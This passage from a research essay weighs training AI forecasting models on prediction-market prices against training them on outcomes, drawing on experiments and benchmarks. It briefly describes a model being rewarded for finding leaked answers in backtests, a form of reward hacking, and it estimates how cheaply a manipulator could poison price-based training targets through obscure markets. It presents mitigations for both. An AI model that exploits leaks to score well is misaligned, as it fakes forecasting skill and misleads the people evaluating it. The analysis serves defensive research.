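They also estimated how much net buying or selling usually accompanies a five-point move. Among contracts where they could detect an effect, the median was $21,773, and the medians for individual topics ranged from $6,800 in culture to $110,183 in sports. Prominent markets took more money to move, but the press also quoted them more often:

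| Markets | Money accompanying a five-point move | Share of moves quoted within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% |

Dividing the money by the chance of being quoted gives $0.7 million to $1.0 million at every level of prominence. Ibrahim and Zaki call this figure "epistemic leverage." They conclude that obscure markets are a minor concern, because the press rarely quotes them.

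That reassurance doesn't extend to training data. A program that collects every listed market gives obscure and prominent ones equal weight as targets, so a manipulator would choose the obscure ones, where prices take less money to move. Suppose a model can't tell apart 100 contracts on some topic, and someone raises 20 of the prices by five points. The average target rises by one point. This would take about $103,000 of trading in the least prominent markets, at $5,171 per contract, compared with about $1.1 million in the most prominent. The final cost could be much lower, because the manipulator could resell the shares.

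A volume filter therefore offers some protection by making manipulation more expensive. Researchers can also record prices on several unannounced dates, so that a manipulator would have to keep the price distorted for longer. This would help less on Manifold, where most of a five-point push survived for a month. Comparing prices across platforms could expose a distortion that affects only one of them.

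A distorted price could also reach a model through the news articles it reads before making a forecast. Only about 1.4% of dislocations led to a quoted price within a week, so this is probably a smaller problem than distorted targets.

Training on outcomes removes most of the danger from distorted targets, because pushing up the price of a contract on a minister's resignation doesn't make the minister resign. One exception is short-lived markets that settle on the price of an asset, such as a cryptocurrency. *Measuring Trade Direction* cites research on these markets, where traders who can move the asset's price can distort the outcome itself and profit at the expense of others.

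### When models trained on prices start trading

Automated programs already make a large share of trades on Manifold. If forecasting models trained on market prices also traded, some of the prices used to train later models would come from the earlier models' forecasts.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, in which the price is a wealth-weighted average of beliefs, gives a simple way to see what could happen. Suppose models trained on past prices hold a share w of the money and people hold the rest. If people overestimate an event's probability by b, past prices were too high by b and the models have learned the same error. The new price error is

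(1 − w)b + wb = b.

The models' trading leaves the error unchanged. Models that had learned the true probability from outcomes would reduce the error to (1 − w)b. With w = 0.3 and b = 0.03, the price would be off by 2.1 percentage points instead of 3.

Feedback can also prolong a temporary distortion. Suppose people's beliefs are correct, but a manipulator raises the prices in one round of training data by five points. Models trained on those prices will overestimate by five points, and their trading will raise the next round's prices by 5w points. If developers retrain only on the latest prices, the error in the following round is 5w² points. With w = 0.3, the error falls from 5 points to 1.5 and then to 0.45. With w = 0.8, it is still 1.6 points after five rounds. In practice, the models would lose money on these trades, so their share of the market should shrink and prices should recover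 sooner.

In this example, everyone has access to the same information. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, considers a market where each investor also has an imperfect private clue. All investors can see the same public record of past prices, company payouts and economic indicators. A more capable AI finds more in that record but has no exclusive data. The market is competitive, so no single investor can move the price, and some random trading makes it harder to infer what others know.

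In the simplest version of the model, an investor's response to a private clue is

β/(γv),

where β is how much the clue changes the expected payoff, γ is the investor's caution and v is the remaining uncertainty. Better analysis of the public record leaves less for the clue to explain, so β falls. It also lowers v, which encourages larger bets. Shimao proves that, under certain conditions, the first effect is stronger when investors initially adopt the better AI. They trade less on their clues, and less private information reaches the price.

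In one numerical example, a measure of how clearly prices reveal new private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI entered the market, then to 2.07 after investors retrained their models on the new prices. In another example, much of the loss after retraining came from investors who had never bought the advanced AI but had retrained on prices that other investors' AI had changed.

In a simulated market of neural networks, wider use of advanced AI increased the forecasting benefit of seeing the price by 12.4% for an observer with limited computing power and reduced it by 6.8% for an advanced observer. The price gave the limited observer conclusions from public data that it could not have reached by itself, while the advanced observer could already reach most of them.

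Shimao found related patterns outside the simulations. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings reports from US companies, adding current market data reduced a simple model's squared forecast error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. In a 50-case test where both models also saw past stock returns, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol changed its earnings forecasts about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 in response to the same hypothetical private estimate. Neither test measured how trading by such models affects prices.

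Part of the argument carries over to event contracts. If a private clue is correct 80% of the time, a trader who starts at 0.50 will move to 0.80 or 0.20, a change of 30 points. If better analysis of public data had already justified a forecast of 0.90, the same clue would move it to 0.97 or 0.69, an average change of only 11 points. The clue still matters when it contradicts the public record.

The sizes of the effects don't carry over to event contracts. Shimao's investors can become more certain about an asset's risk without changing their forecast of its average payoff. But if a contract pays $1 or nothing and the forecast probability that it pays is q, the variance is q(1 − q), so the forecast determines the risk. A share also has a long history of prices and payouts, whereas an event contract settles only once, although models can learn from similar contracts. And the assumption that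 no trader can move the price fails in a market where a $2 bet moves it by five points.

These changes could make prices better training targets for a small model that reads only public news. Traders with capable AI are less likely to overlook details in the news that the model has used. If traders also rely less on private clues, prices will vary less around the best forecast the model could make from public information. But prices could become worse targets for a model that reads obscure local reports, because traders may stop collecting such reports.

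## Whether later prices give faster and denser feedback

A contract on a November election has a price today and a new one every day until the vote. Prices might therefore help training because they arrive sooner than the outcome and because each question has many prices but only one outcome. Speed matters only for open questions, because a researcher can download a resolved question's outcome as quickly as its price history. Having many prices per question could help with both open and resolved questions.

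### Training a forecast toward the next one

The idea of learning from a later forecast is much older than language models. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who estimates every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the estimate is 50%, and on Tuesday it is 75%. The usual method waits until Saturday and compares both estimates with the weather. Temporal-difference learning corrects Monday's estimate on Tuesday:

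new forecast = old forecast + α × (next forecast − old forecast)

where α is the step size. If α is 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday rises from 0.50 to 0.525. Training on the outcome would raise it to 0.55 if Saturday is wet and lower it to 0.45 if Saturday is dry. Tuesday's forecast reflects what the forecaster has learned since Monday, but it doesn't depend on luck between Wednesday and Saturday.

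The two methods are closely related. If the forecasts are P₁ to Pₙ, the error of the first is the sum of all the later changes:

y − P₁ = (P₂ − P₁) + (P₃ − P₂) + … + (y − Pₙ)

Sutton proves that if each change in the forecast is used to correct all earlier forecasts in full, the total correction is the same as in outcome training. The only advantage is that a computer can spread the work over time and store less. The results differ if the correction shrinks for older forecasts, which Sutton achieves by multiplying it by a factor λ for each step back in time. Setting λ to 1 gives outcome training, and setting it to 0 trains each forecast only toward the next one.

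In Sutton's method, the later forecast comes from the model being trained. This could work for events that no market covers, and Lee and colleagues suggest it even for vague questions, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. They caution that an inaccurate model's later forecasts may be too noisy to use. Training must also eventually compare some forecasts with outcomes, because a model that answers 50% every day always matches its own next forecast.

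*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts the same open question repeatedly. Each time, it compares its new research with earlier attempts and writes short instructions for the next one, such as which source to check. The paper reports better results with this method than with repeated forecasting alone. But the model's weights don't change, so the experiment doesn't test training on later forecasts.

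### Using a series of prices as targets

With market prices in place of the model's own later forecasts, training on one contract could work like this:

1. On day 0, the model reads the news and makes several forecasts, each written q₀.
2. On day 7, the researcher records the price m₇, gives each forecast a reward of −(q₀ − m₇)² and updates the model.
3. The model reads the latest news and makes new forecasts, q₇. On day 14, their reward is −(q₇ − m₁₄)².
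4. The cycle repeats until the contract resolves, and the outcome y is the target for the last forecasts.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment with this schedule. Dai and colleagues came close, since their target included prices from the whole time a market was open, but they used supervised training and combined those prices with outcomes.

Suppose the true probability on day 0 is 0.40, and the coming week's news will move it to 0.70 or 0.10 with equal chance. If traders price the contract correctly, the day-7 price, m₇, averages 0.40. Both possible prices are 0.30 from that average, so the variance of m₇ is 0.09. The outcome's variance is 0.24. The difference of 0.15 is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after day 7.

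| Forecast q₀ | Reward if m₇ = 0.70 | Reward if m₇ = 0.10 | Average price reward | Average outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| 0.40 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| 0.60 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

On average, both rewards are highest for a forecast of 0.40, and by the same margins, but the price reward is less noisy. Estimating the true probability with a standard error of 0.03 would take 100 comparable contracts using later prices, or 267 using outcomes.

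Later prices bring back the problem with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the model's answers lie close together anywhere between 0.10 and 0.70, the division makes the upward push after good news equal in size to the downward push after bad news. Good and bad news are equally likely, so training doesn't move the model toward 0.40 rather than 0.20 or 0.60. Researchers who train on later prices should leave out the division, as they should with outcomes.

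### Biased prices and overreaction

Training on a biased later price still gives the model the wrong probability. If traders are five points too optimistic on day 7 whatever the news, the price is 0.75 or 0.15 and the model learns 0.45 instead of 0.40. By the crossover formula, outcomes become the better target after 0.15/0.05² = 60 comparable questions.

Overreaction does less harm if it is symmetrical. Suppose traders move the price 20% too far in both directions, to 0.76 or 0.04. The average is still 0.40, and the variance rises to 0.13, about half the variance of the outcome. But if traders overreact only to good news, so that the price rises to 0.80 or falls to 0.10, the average is 0.45 and the model learns a bias of five percentage points.

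Sutton's factor h offers a compromise. With one later price followed by the outcome, the target for the first forecast becomes

(1 − h)m₇ + h·y.

At h = 0.5, half of a five-point bias in m₇ remains and the variance is about 0.13. This target resembles the blended target from Lee and colleagues' penalty, but uses the later price instead of the price on the forecast date.

Lee and colleagues also suggest using later prices that have moved far from the original price and are close to 0 or 1, because such prices nearly settle the question. Selecting contracts this way could create a new bias. If a researcher kept only the contracts in the example that had fallen to 0.10, the model would learn 0.10 instead of 0.40.

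### What a later price adds

If the day-0 price always equaled the event's true probability, it would be a better target than the day-7 price, which would equal that probability only on average. But traders make mistakes, and they may correct some of them within a week. Suppose the true probability is 0.40, but traders price the event at 0.30 because they missed a local report that the model has read. If traders find the report within the week, the day-7 price will average 0.40. Rewarding the model for matching the day-7 price would then teach it to use the report, while rewarding it for matching the day-0 price would teach it to ignore the report.

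A week may be too short for a price to correct itself. When Rasooly and Rozzi artificially moved prices on Manifold, three quarters of the change remained after a week, and a model trained on day-7 prices would have learned that remaining distortion. If traders share a mistaken belief and no news contradicts it, the price may stay wrong until the outcome is known.

More prices don't necessarily provide more information about the day-0 forecast, q₀. If the day-7 price, m₇, is correct, the day-14 price, m₁₄, is m₇ plus the effect of another week's unpredictable news, so using both as targets for q₀ only adds noise. The later price helps if m₇ contains an error that traders have since corrected.

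The main benefit of a series is that forecasts made on different dates can have different targets. Suppose the model forecasts on day 0 and day 7. If the researcher scores both forecasts against the outcome, chance events after day 7 affect both targets, and the targets' deviations from the true probabilities have a correlation of 0.79. If the researcher scores the first forecast against m₇ instead, the correlation is zero. Repeated forecasts of the same event, as in *AlphaBet*, would then provide more independent evidence than when they all share one outcome.

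### Past questions and leaked answers

Researchers who prefer to train on outcomes can avoid the wait by using past questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues mixed forecasts over different time spans in each batch of 32 events. This is easy when the outcomes are already known, because a two-month forecast takes no longer to score than a two-day one.

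Such questions are limited, especially for new models. Lee and colleagues point out that older models have more usable questions after their cutoffs but are less capable and know less about recent trends. They suggest adding earlier events that models recall poorly, such as how two items compared, and training on invented events.

Answers to past questions can also leak to the model. If an event happened and its day-0 price was 0.40, a model that finds the answer and forecasts 1 gets an outcome reward of 0, while a model that forecasts 0.40 without the leak gets −0.36. Training would therefore reward the model for finding leaks. With the day-0 price as the target, the two rewards are reversed, so a leaked outcome gives the model no advantage, although a leaked price would.

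Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built an archive of 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million news articles for replaying past questions. A model can search only articles dated on or before the day of its forecast. The date comes from publication data on the page for 58.6% of the articles, from the page's last modification for 28.3%, and from the day a program collected the page for the rest.

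None of these dates is a complete safeguard, because a website can add later news to an article without changing its recorded date. Ye and colleagues therefore schedule no forecasts in the two days before a market's recorded close. They also have a language model check the retrieved articles for signs of the answer.

*Forecast-Dojo* scores forecasts against outcomes, not prices, and never shows prices to the models. It uses prices to select events, provide a benchmark and help choose forecast dates. The schedule divides each event's life into periods and picks one date from each, giving price movement a weight of 0.7 and the total volume of news a weight of 0.3. This concentrates forecasts on days when traders changed their minds and may have overreacted.

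In the paper's one training experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned by imitating a larger model's research and forecasts, with neither prices nor outcomes as a reward. Its Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, improved from 0.924 to 0.749, only slightly better than the 0.771 for giving every option the same probability. The training data covered 1,028 events and 3,965 forecast dates, the same numbers as in *AlphaBet*, so *AlphaBet* probably shows what outcome rewards can achieve with this archive.

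How events are selected could bias training on outcomes. Ye and colleagues drop an event if the winning option's average price was above roughly 0.95. Suppose 100 favorites trade steadily at 0.97 and 97 of them win. The filter removes those 97 events but can keep the three upsets. A model trained on the remaining outcomes would learn to expect far too many upsets, but the original prices would still be correct targets.

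The archive provides some evidence that later prices contain new information. The market's Brier score fell from 0.597 in the first third of an event's forecast dates to 0.438 in the last third. If prices were correct at both stages, the difference of 0.159 would be the variance of the later prices around the earlier ones, and the outcome's variance would be 0.597, almost four times as large. The advantage is probably smaller, because another filter favors events whose prices moved toward the eventual result.

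### Daily outcomes in FutureWorld

A model that makes its forecast before the event cannot have seen the outcome, and questions that resolve soon keep the wait for feedback short. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models this way every day. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and generates about 2,000 questions, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. It then filters out unsuitable questions and selects 500 from a balanced mix of subjects.

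At 20:00 each day, the model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. The system stores the research and forecasts. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes and trains the model with GRPO, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The model starts its next batch of forecasts half an hour before training on the previous one. With price updates every seven days, the stored forecasts would come from a much older version of the model, unless training paused in the meantime.

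Han and colleagues trained three models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days on two graphics processors. They tested the original models and each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training continued. All three models also improved on a separate set of questions in other formats, where some results were better than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search.

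Even one-day questions don't always have an answer the next day. Over five observed days, an average of 35.65% had no outcome available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. At that rate, eight days of training would provide about 2,600 outcomes from 4,000 questions. Han and colleagues recognize that some of the discarded questions would have had outcomes later, and they list longer delays as an unsolved problem. They wait an extra day for outcomes on the separate test questions.

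The models could also visit prediction markets and betting sites during their research. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to look up the odds, even though the reward used only outcomes.

*FutureWorld* shows that training on live outcomes can be fast, but it doesn't show that the resulting skill extends to distant events. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature depends mostly on finding and reading a current weather report, while forecasting whether a government will survive for two years requires judgments about events that haven't been announced. The 500 questions from one evening may also depend on the same storm or stock market fall, so they provide less evidence than 500 independent questions would.

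### Grading the research before the event

A researcher can also reward the quality of a model's reasoning without waiting for a price or an outcome. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. The model does its research in segments. After each one, it summarizes its evidence and current probability, then discards the raw search results.

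Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment without access to the outcome. It assesses the searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the basis for the probability and the accuracy of the summary. Each area has three criteria worth up to two points, and the reward is the average on a scale from 0 to 1. A segment with fabricated facts or other serious errors receives a reward of −1 instead.

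Chai and colleagues first taught the model to use the new research format by imitation. They then trained separate versions with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. These are the Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and 126 Polymarket questions:

| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard research | 0.198 | 0.221 |
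| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 |

On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before training with rubric rewards. The gain from PPO was larger on ForecastBench. But when Chai and colleagues used the same rubric and PPO without dividing the research into segments, the score hardly changed on ForecastBench (0.197) and worsened on Polymarket, from 0.221 to about 0.238. GRPO did better than PPO when the research wasn't divided. The benefit of the rubric rewards seems to depend on the training method and on how the model organizes its research. Without a matching version trained on outcomes or prices, we can't tell whether the rubric was the better reward.

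Chai and colleagues prove that grading segments can reduce noise without changing the average direction of training. The proof assumes that each grade is calibrated, meaning that it equals the expected final reward given the research so far. Later prices must meet a similar condition. A language model's grades may not be calibrated, and a grader that scores persuasive arguments above sound ones isn't corrected by anything like the losses traders take on a wrong price.

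Chai and colleagues examined 150 research runs on 30 Polymarket questions and found that runs with reasoning errors predicted the outcome about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But if those errors really made no difference to accuracy, training a model to avoid them wouldn't make it more accurate. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect on accuracy.

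### Questions that resolve years ahead

Prices have their clearest speed advantage on questions that take years to resolve. If a model's knowledge cutoff was a year ago, no three-year question asked since then can have resolved. A researcher could use older questions, but the model may have memorized the events. All the training events in *Forecast-Dojo* opened and closed within a nine-month period, and all its evaluation events within a three-month period.

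Researchers could divide a question that takes a long time to resolve into ones that resolve sooner. For a question about landing people on Mars, they could ask whether a test flight will succeed. Someone still has to estimate how much a successful test changes the chance of a landing, and a market price provides such an estimate.

Prices of long-dated contracts can be especially unreliable because betting against them ties up money for years. In the earlier example of an event with a 2% chance, the Yes price could stay near 7 cents with one year to settlement and near 19 cents with four. With three years left, it could still be about 15 cents. The problem also affects events with even odds, for which any Yes price between 41 and 59 cents would leave no profitable trade four years before settlement.

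Waiting a week for a later price doesn't help much with such a contract. If the true probability is 0.40 and the uncertainty resolves evenly over four years, a correct price typically moves by only 3.4 points in a week, so the later price does little to correct an earlier mistake. After a year, the typical movement is about 24 points, and the later price contains much more new information. But a year is longer than the wait for any outcome in *Forecast-Dojo*.

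Prices have a smaller advantage for questions that resolve within a few months, because researchers can use past outcomes. Prices may still help when a newly released model has few resolved questions after its cutoff, or when comparable outcomes are scarce, as with national elections. For events that resolve within days, *FutureWorld* leaves little reason to use prices just for speed.

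## Whether a model trained on prices can beat the market

A model trained on prices can beat the market because prices contain random errors that nothing in the news predicts, and a model that learns from many prices averages them out. Bereket and Leskovec and the 2025 position paper by Lee and colleagues each raise a version of the objection that such a model can at best tie with the market, because a price reward is highest when the forecast equals the price. The objection would be right if the model could predict every price exactly.

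### When an imitator beats its target

Suppose 200 similar contracts each have a true probability of 0.30, and careless trades have left half of them priced at 0.25 and half at 0.35. If nothing in the model's inputs distinguishes the two halves, the forecast that best fits the prices is 0.30 for every contract. The model's forecasts are then exactly right, although every price is off by five points. Its expected Brier score is 0.2100, compared with 0.2125 for the market. This advantage is real but hard to detect, because it would take about 1,300 independent outcomes to reach two standard errors.

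Averaging also removes differences between prices that aren't errors. Traders may know things that the model's news summary leaves out. Let k be the typical amount by which this extra knowledge moves the true probability. As in the crossover formula, b is the error that all the prices share and s is the typical size of their random errors. Compared with a forecaster who has the traders' information and makes no mistakes, the expected Brier scores are worse by

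market: b² + s²

model: b² + k²

if the model has learned from enough prices. The model beats the market when s is larger than k. The shared error b is in both lines, so it makes both forecasts worse without changing which is better.

| Random error s | Traders' extra knowledge k | Shared error b | Market's added Brier score | Model's added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |
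| 5 points | 3 points | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 3 points | 0.0034 | 0.0018 |
| 5 points | 20 points | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |

The last row matches the earlier example, in which traders read the local press but the model has seen only national polls. The model loses badly there even though it has learned the average price perfectly.

Rewarding a model for matching market prices teaches it to ignore whatever traders overlook, so its only advantage over the market is that it removes noise. It therefore has the best chance in thin markets, where prices are noisier. It could also learn from the better prices in busy markets and then forecast questions that trade in thin ones.

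Nobody seems to have trained a language model only on prices and then compared it with the market on resolved outcomes. The closest evidence is from football, where the ratings that Wunderlich and Memmert trained on bookmakers' odds remained less accurate than the odds. That fits the formula, since bookmakers know about injuries and team selection, which a single rating per team does not include.

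A score measured against prices, like the one Levy used, can't show whether a model beats the market. Suppose the price is 0.62 and the true probability is 0.72. Forecasts of 0.72 and 0.52 are both ten points from the price, so both get a price reward of −0.01, while the price gets a perfect 0. No forecaster can score higher than the market on this measure, however accurate it is. When scored against outcomes, the forecast of 0.72 does better than the price by 0.01 on average, and the forecast of 0.52 does worse by 0.03.

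### Less accurate than the market but profitable

The best outcome-trained model from Turtel and colleagues scored 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions, while market prices recorded at the same moments scored better, at 0.151. The prices were also better calibrated, with an error of 0.043. Betting on the model's forecasts still made money in a simulation.

The simulation bought one share on every question, choosing Yes if the forecast was above the last quoted price and No if it was below. It added one cent to each price for fees and slippage (the difference between the quoted price and what a buyer pays). The shares cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52, a return of 12%.

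A model can have a worse Brier score than the market and still bet against it profitably, because the choice of bet depends only on which side of the price the forecast is on, while the Brier score also depends on how far away it is. Suppose the price is 0.50, the model's forecast is 0.80 and the true probability is 0.60. The model's error is 20 points and the market's is 10, so the market has the better expected Brier score. But a Yes share bought at 51 cents is worth 60 cents on average. Before costs, a bet is profitable on average whenever the true probability is on the model's side of the price. The model has the better expected Brier score only if the true probability is closer to its forecast than to the price, which in this example means above 0.65.

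The Brier losses and the betting profits also came from different questions. Suppose the market correctly prices an event at 0.97 and the model says 0.80. This adds 0.029 to the model's expected Brier score, but the simulated bet loses only one cent per share on average, by paying 4 cents for a No share worth 3. On questions where the market was confident, the model's bets did no better than chance. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied and returned about 20%.

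The profit depends heavily on the assumed trading cost. The $52 profit is 4.1 cents per share after the assumed one-cent cost, or 5.1 cents before it. If buyers had paid three cents above the quoted price, the return would have been about 6%, and at a little over five cents it would have disappeared. Costs of that size are plausible in a thin market, where an eight-cent gap between bid and ask is enough to make buyers pay four cents above the displayed midpoint.

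One-share bets also avoid moving the price. In the least prominent Polymarket contracts, Ibrahim and Zaki associate about $5,000 of trading with a five-point price move, which would eliminate the model's average advantage. Turtel and colleagues say the simulation does not estimate what the model could earn in financial markets.

If the bets were independent and the prices correct, chance would produce a total profit or loss of about $14, so a profit of $52 would be unusual. But many Polymarket questions depend on the same events. All four models in the simulation made money, including the untrained one, so training can't be the only source of the profit. The average share cost 34 cents, which suggests that the model mostly bought the cheaper side. Comparing the model with a rule of always buying the cheaper share would have been useful, but Turtel and colleagues don't report that comparison.

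There is also a more general connection between betting profits and accuracy. Suppose a trader buys q − m shares on each question, betting more when the disagreement is larger and selling when the number is negative. Let G be the average profit before costs, and D the average squared distance between forecast and price. Then

model's Brier score − market's Brier score = D − 2G.

A model can therefore score worse than the market and still have a positive G. Whenever G is positive, mixing a small amount of the model's forecast into the price improves on the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system scored 0.126 on a set of questions from heavily traded markets and the market scored 0.111, but a combination of the two beat both. By the formula, the system's forecasts must typically have differed from the price by more than 12 points, and in the right direction often enough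 to be useful.

### More accurate than the market but unprofitable

A model can also have a better Brier score than the market and still lose money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests how well language models forecast live Kalshi markets. The researchers used general-purpose models, which they did not train on outcomes or prices, and gave each one the same news and the current market prices. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score (0.184) than the market (0.187). But a simulated trader betting on GPT-5's forecasts got back only $0.943 for each dollar bet.

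The difference in Brier scores is too small to establish that GPT-5 was more accurate, since each score has a margin of error of about 0.006. The evidence for a betting loss is clearer, since the 95% interval for the amount returned per dollar is roughly $0.90 to $0.985. Part of the loss probably comes from trading costs. If Yes and No each cost 52 cents, a trader with no advantage loses about 4% on average.

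Bet size also affects profit. The simulation spends one dollar on every market, so it buys many shares of cheap contracts. Suppose a contract costs 3 cents, the model predicts a 4% chance and the true chance is 2%. The dollar buys 33 shares and returns about 67 cents on average, yet the model's expected Brier score is only 0.0003 worse than the market's. Turtel and colleagues bought one share per question, so cheap contracts had much less influence on their result.

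GPT-5's score doesn't show independent forecasting ability either, because the model could see the price. Yang and colleagues found on a sample of 100 events that models given only market data were nearly as accurate on average as models given market data and news. The full set of events is also narrow, with 76% coming from sports.

### Early prices and uncertain questions

In Prophet Arena, several leading models were more accurate than the market when they forecast far in advance. Prices improved faster than the models' forecasts as events approached, and the market was the most accurate in the last three hours before an event resolved. Yang and colleagues leave those three hours out of their main results because forecasts at that stage mostly test access to breaking news. That is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but it removes the period in which the market is hardest to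 beat.

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, found a similar pattern without showing the models any prices. They gave ten general-purpose models 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. They measured skill as 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's, so a positive number means that the model was more accurate. These are the results for two of the stronger models, both with web search:

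| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | +0.085 |
| One quarter | +0.059 | −0.095 |
| Halfway | −0.136 | −0.344 |
| Three quarters | −0.165 | −0.595 |
| Just before closing | −0.829 | −0.960 |
| All five together | −0.068 | −0.252 |

The first forecast came 1% of the way through each market's life, or less than a day after opening for the median market, which lasted 89 days. Few people may have traded by then, so the early lead could reflect poor prices more than good forecasts. The models could also have been helped by articles published after the forecast date that the search tool's date filter missed. But those articles can't explain all of the early lead, because GPT-5.2 did even better at that point without search (+0.125).

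The models also did best when the market was most uncertain. When the price was within ten points of 50%, Claude's skill was +0.301, and seven of the ten models beat the market. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, every model did much worse than the market, and Claude's skill was −0.692. This is consistent with Turtel and colleagues' simulation, which showed profits on questions priced near 50%.

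Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 points in 303 forecasts. Its forecast was closer to the outcome than the price was in 81% of the disagreements where the price was near 50%, but in only 20% of those where the price was near 0% or 100%. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri give no margins of error for these subgroups, and the 68 disagreements near 50% include repeated forecasts of the same markets.

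None of this shows that training on prices would preserve the early advantage. A model trained on opening prices would learn to match them on average, including where Claude's forecasts were more accurate. A model trained on later prices might do better, because those prices were much harder to beat.

### Models that already have the price

ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and each of these includes a recent market price or crowd forecast. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the startup Cassi had ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions. It was the first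 named system to do so, though its overall difference from the superforecasters was not statistically significant.

Cassi's system searches for evidence, combines forecasts from several language models and has another model review their reasoning. The institute's description doesn't mention training on outcomes or prices. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions.

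A model can rank above human forecasters without beating the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it uses prices from the day the forecasts were due, while the prices given in the questions were ten days older.

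Dominus therefore also calculated what an entry would score by copying the older price. Copying would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying the price they were given. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying would have.

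Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. Their Brier scores were 0.022 and 0.017 better than those of the newer market prices. Both differences are statistically significant if one tests only these two forecasters, which is defensible because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. But systems on this leaderboard can use outside tools, so Cassi's could have looked up newer prices than the one in the question.

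Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) makes a related criticism. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the comparison. It points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in the questions. It also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions, and the system's explanations cited market-based trackers as a main source.

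Subtracting the market's score from each model's score doesn't separate copying from independent skill, because the model that best copies the market price can still rank first. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) proves that if all the models answer the same questions, the subtraction takes the same number from every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

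Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much a model's forecasts add to the price. It fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then added the model's forecast and recorded the improvement in the log score. Across about 371,000 forecasts from 2024 to 2026, the improvement averaged about 0.001, with no upward trend. Superforecasters' forecasts improved the score by about 0.09. If the formula typically gave a probability of 0.70 to what happened, adding the models' forecasts would raise that to 0.701, while adding the superforecasters' would raise it to about 0.77.

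The figure for superforecasters is much less certain because it comes from a single round with 56 market questions. The figure for the models covers mostly standard models with simple prompts, and systems that did their own research appeared to add somewhat more. Dominus also found that half of ForecastBench's questions had prices within five points of 0 or 1, which leaves little room for improvement. Turtel and colleagues' model had no advantage on such questions.

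### Tournaments and real-money trading

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for about $2,000, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article describes the contest's bots as built on general-purpose language models and doesn't report that Liang trained his on outcomes or prices.

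The Cup compares individual entrants with each other, so winning it doesn't mean beating a market. Rankings also depend on how many questions people answer. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot run by Metaculus ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But it also ranked 33rd among just the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

Mantic's system beat the Metaculus community prediction in the fall 2025 Cup. According to Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines, it did so without fine-tuning. Mantic later trained a model on outcomes, but there is no published comparison of that model with a market. When Mantic looked for the best mixture of five forecasts from different models, two of the five came from the trained model. This suggests that outcome training gave the model different errors from the other models, although Mantic seems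 to have chosen and tested the mixture on the same questions.

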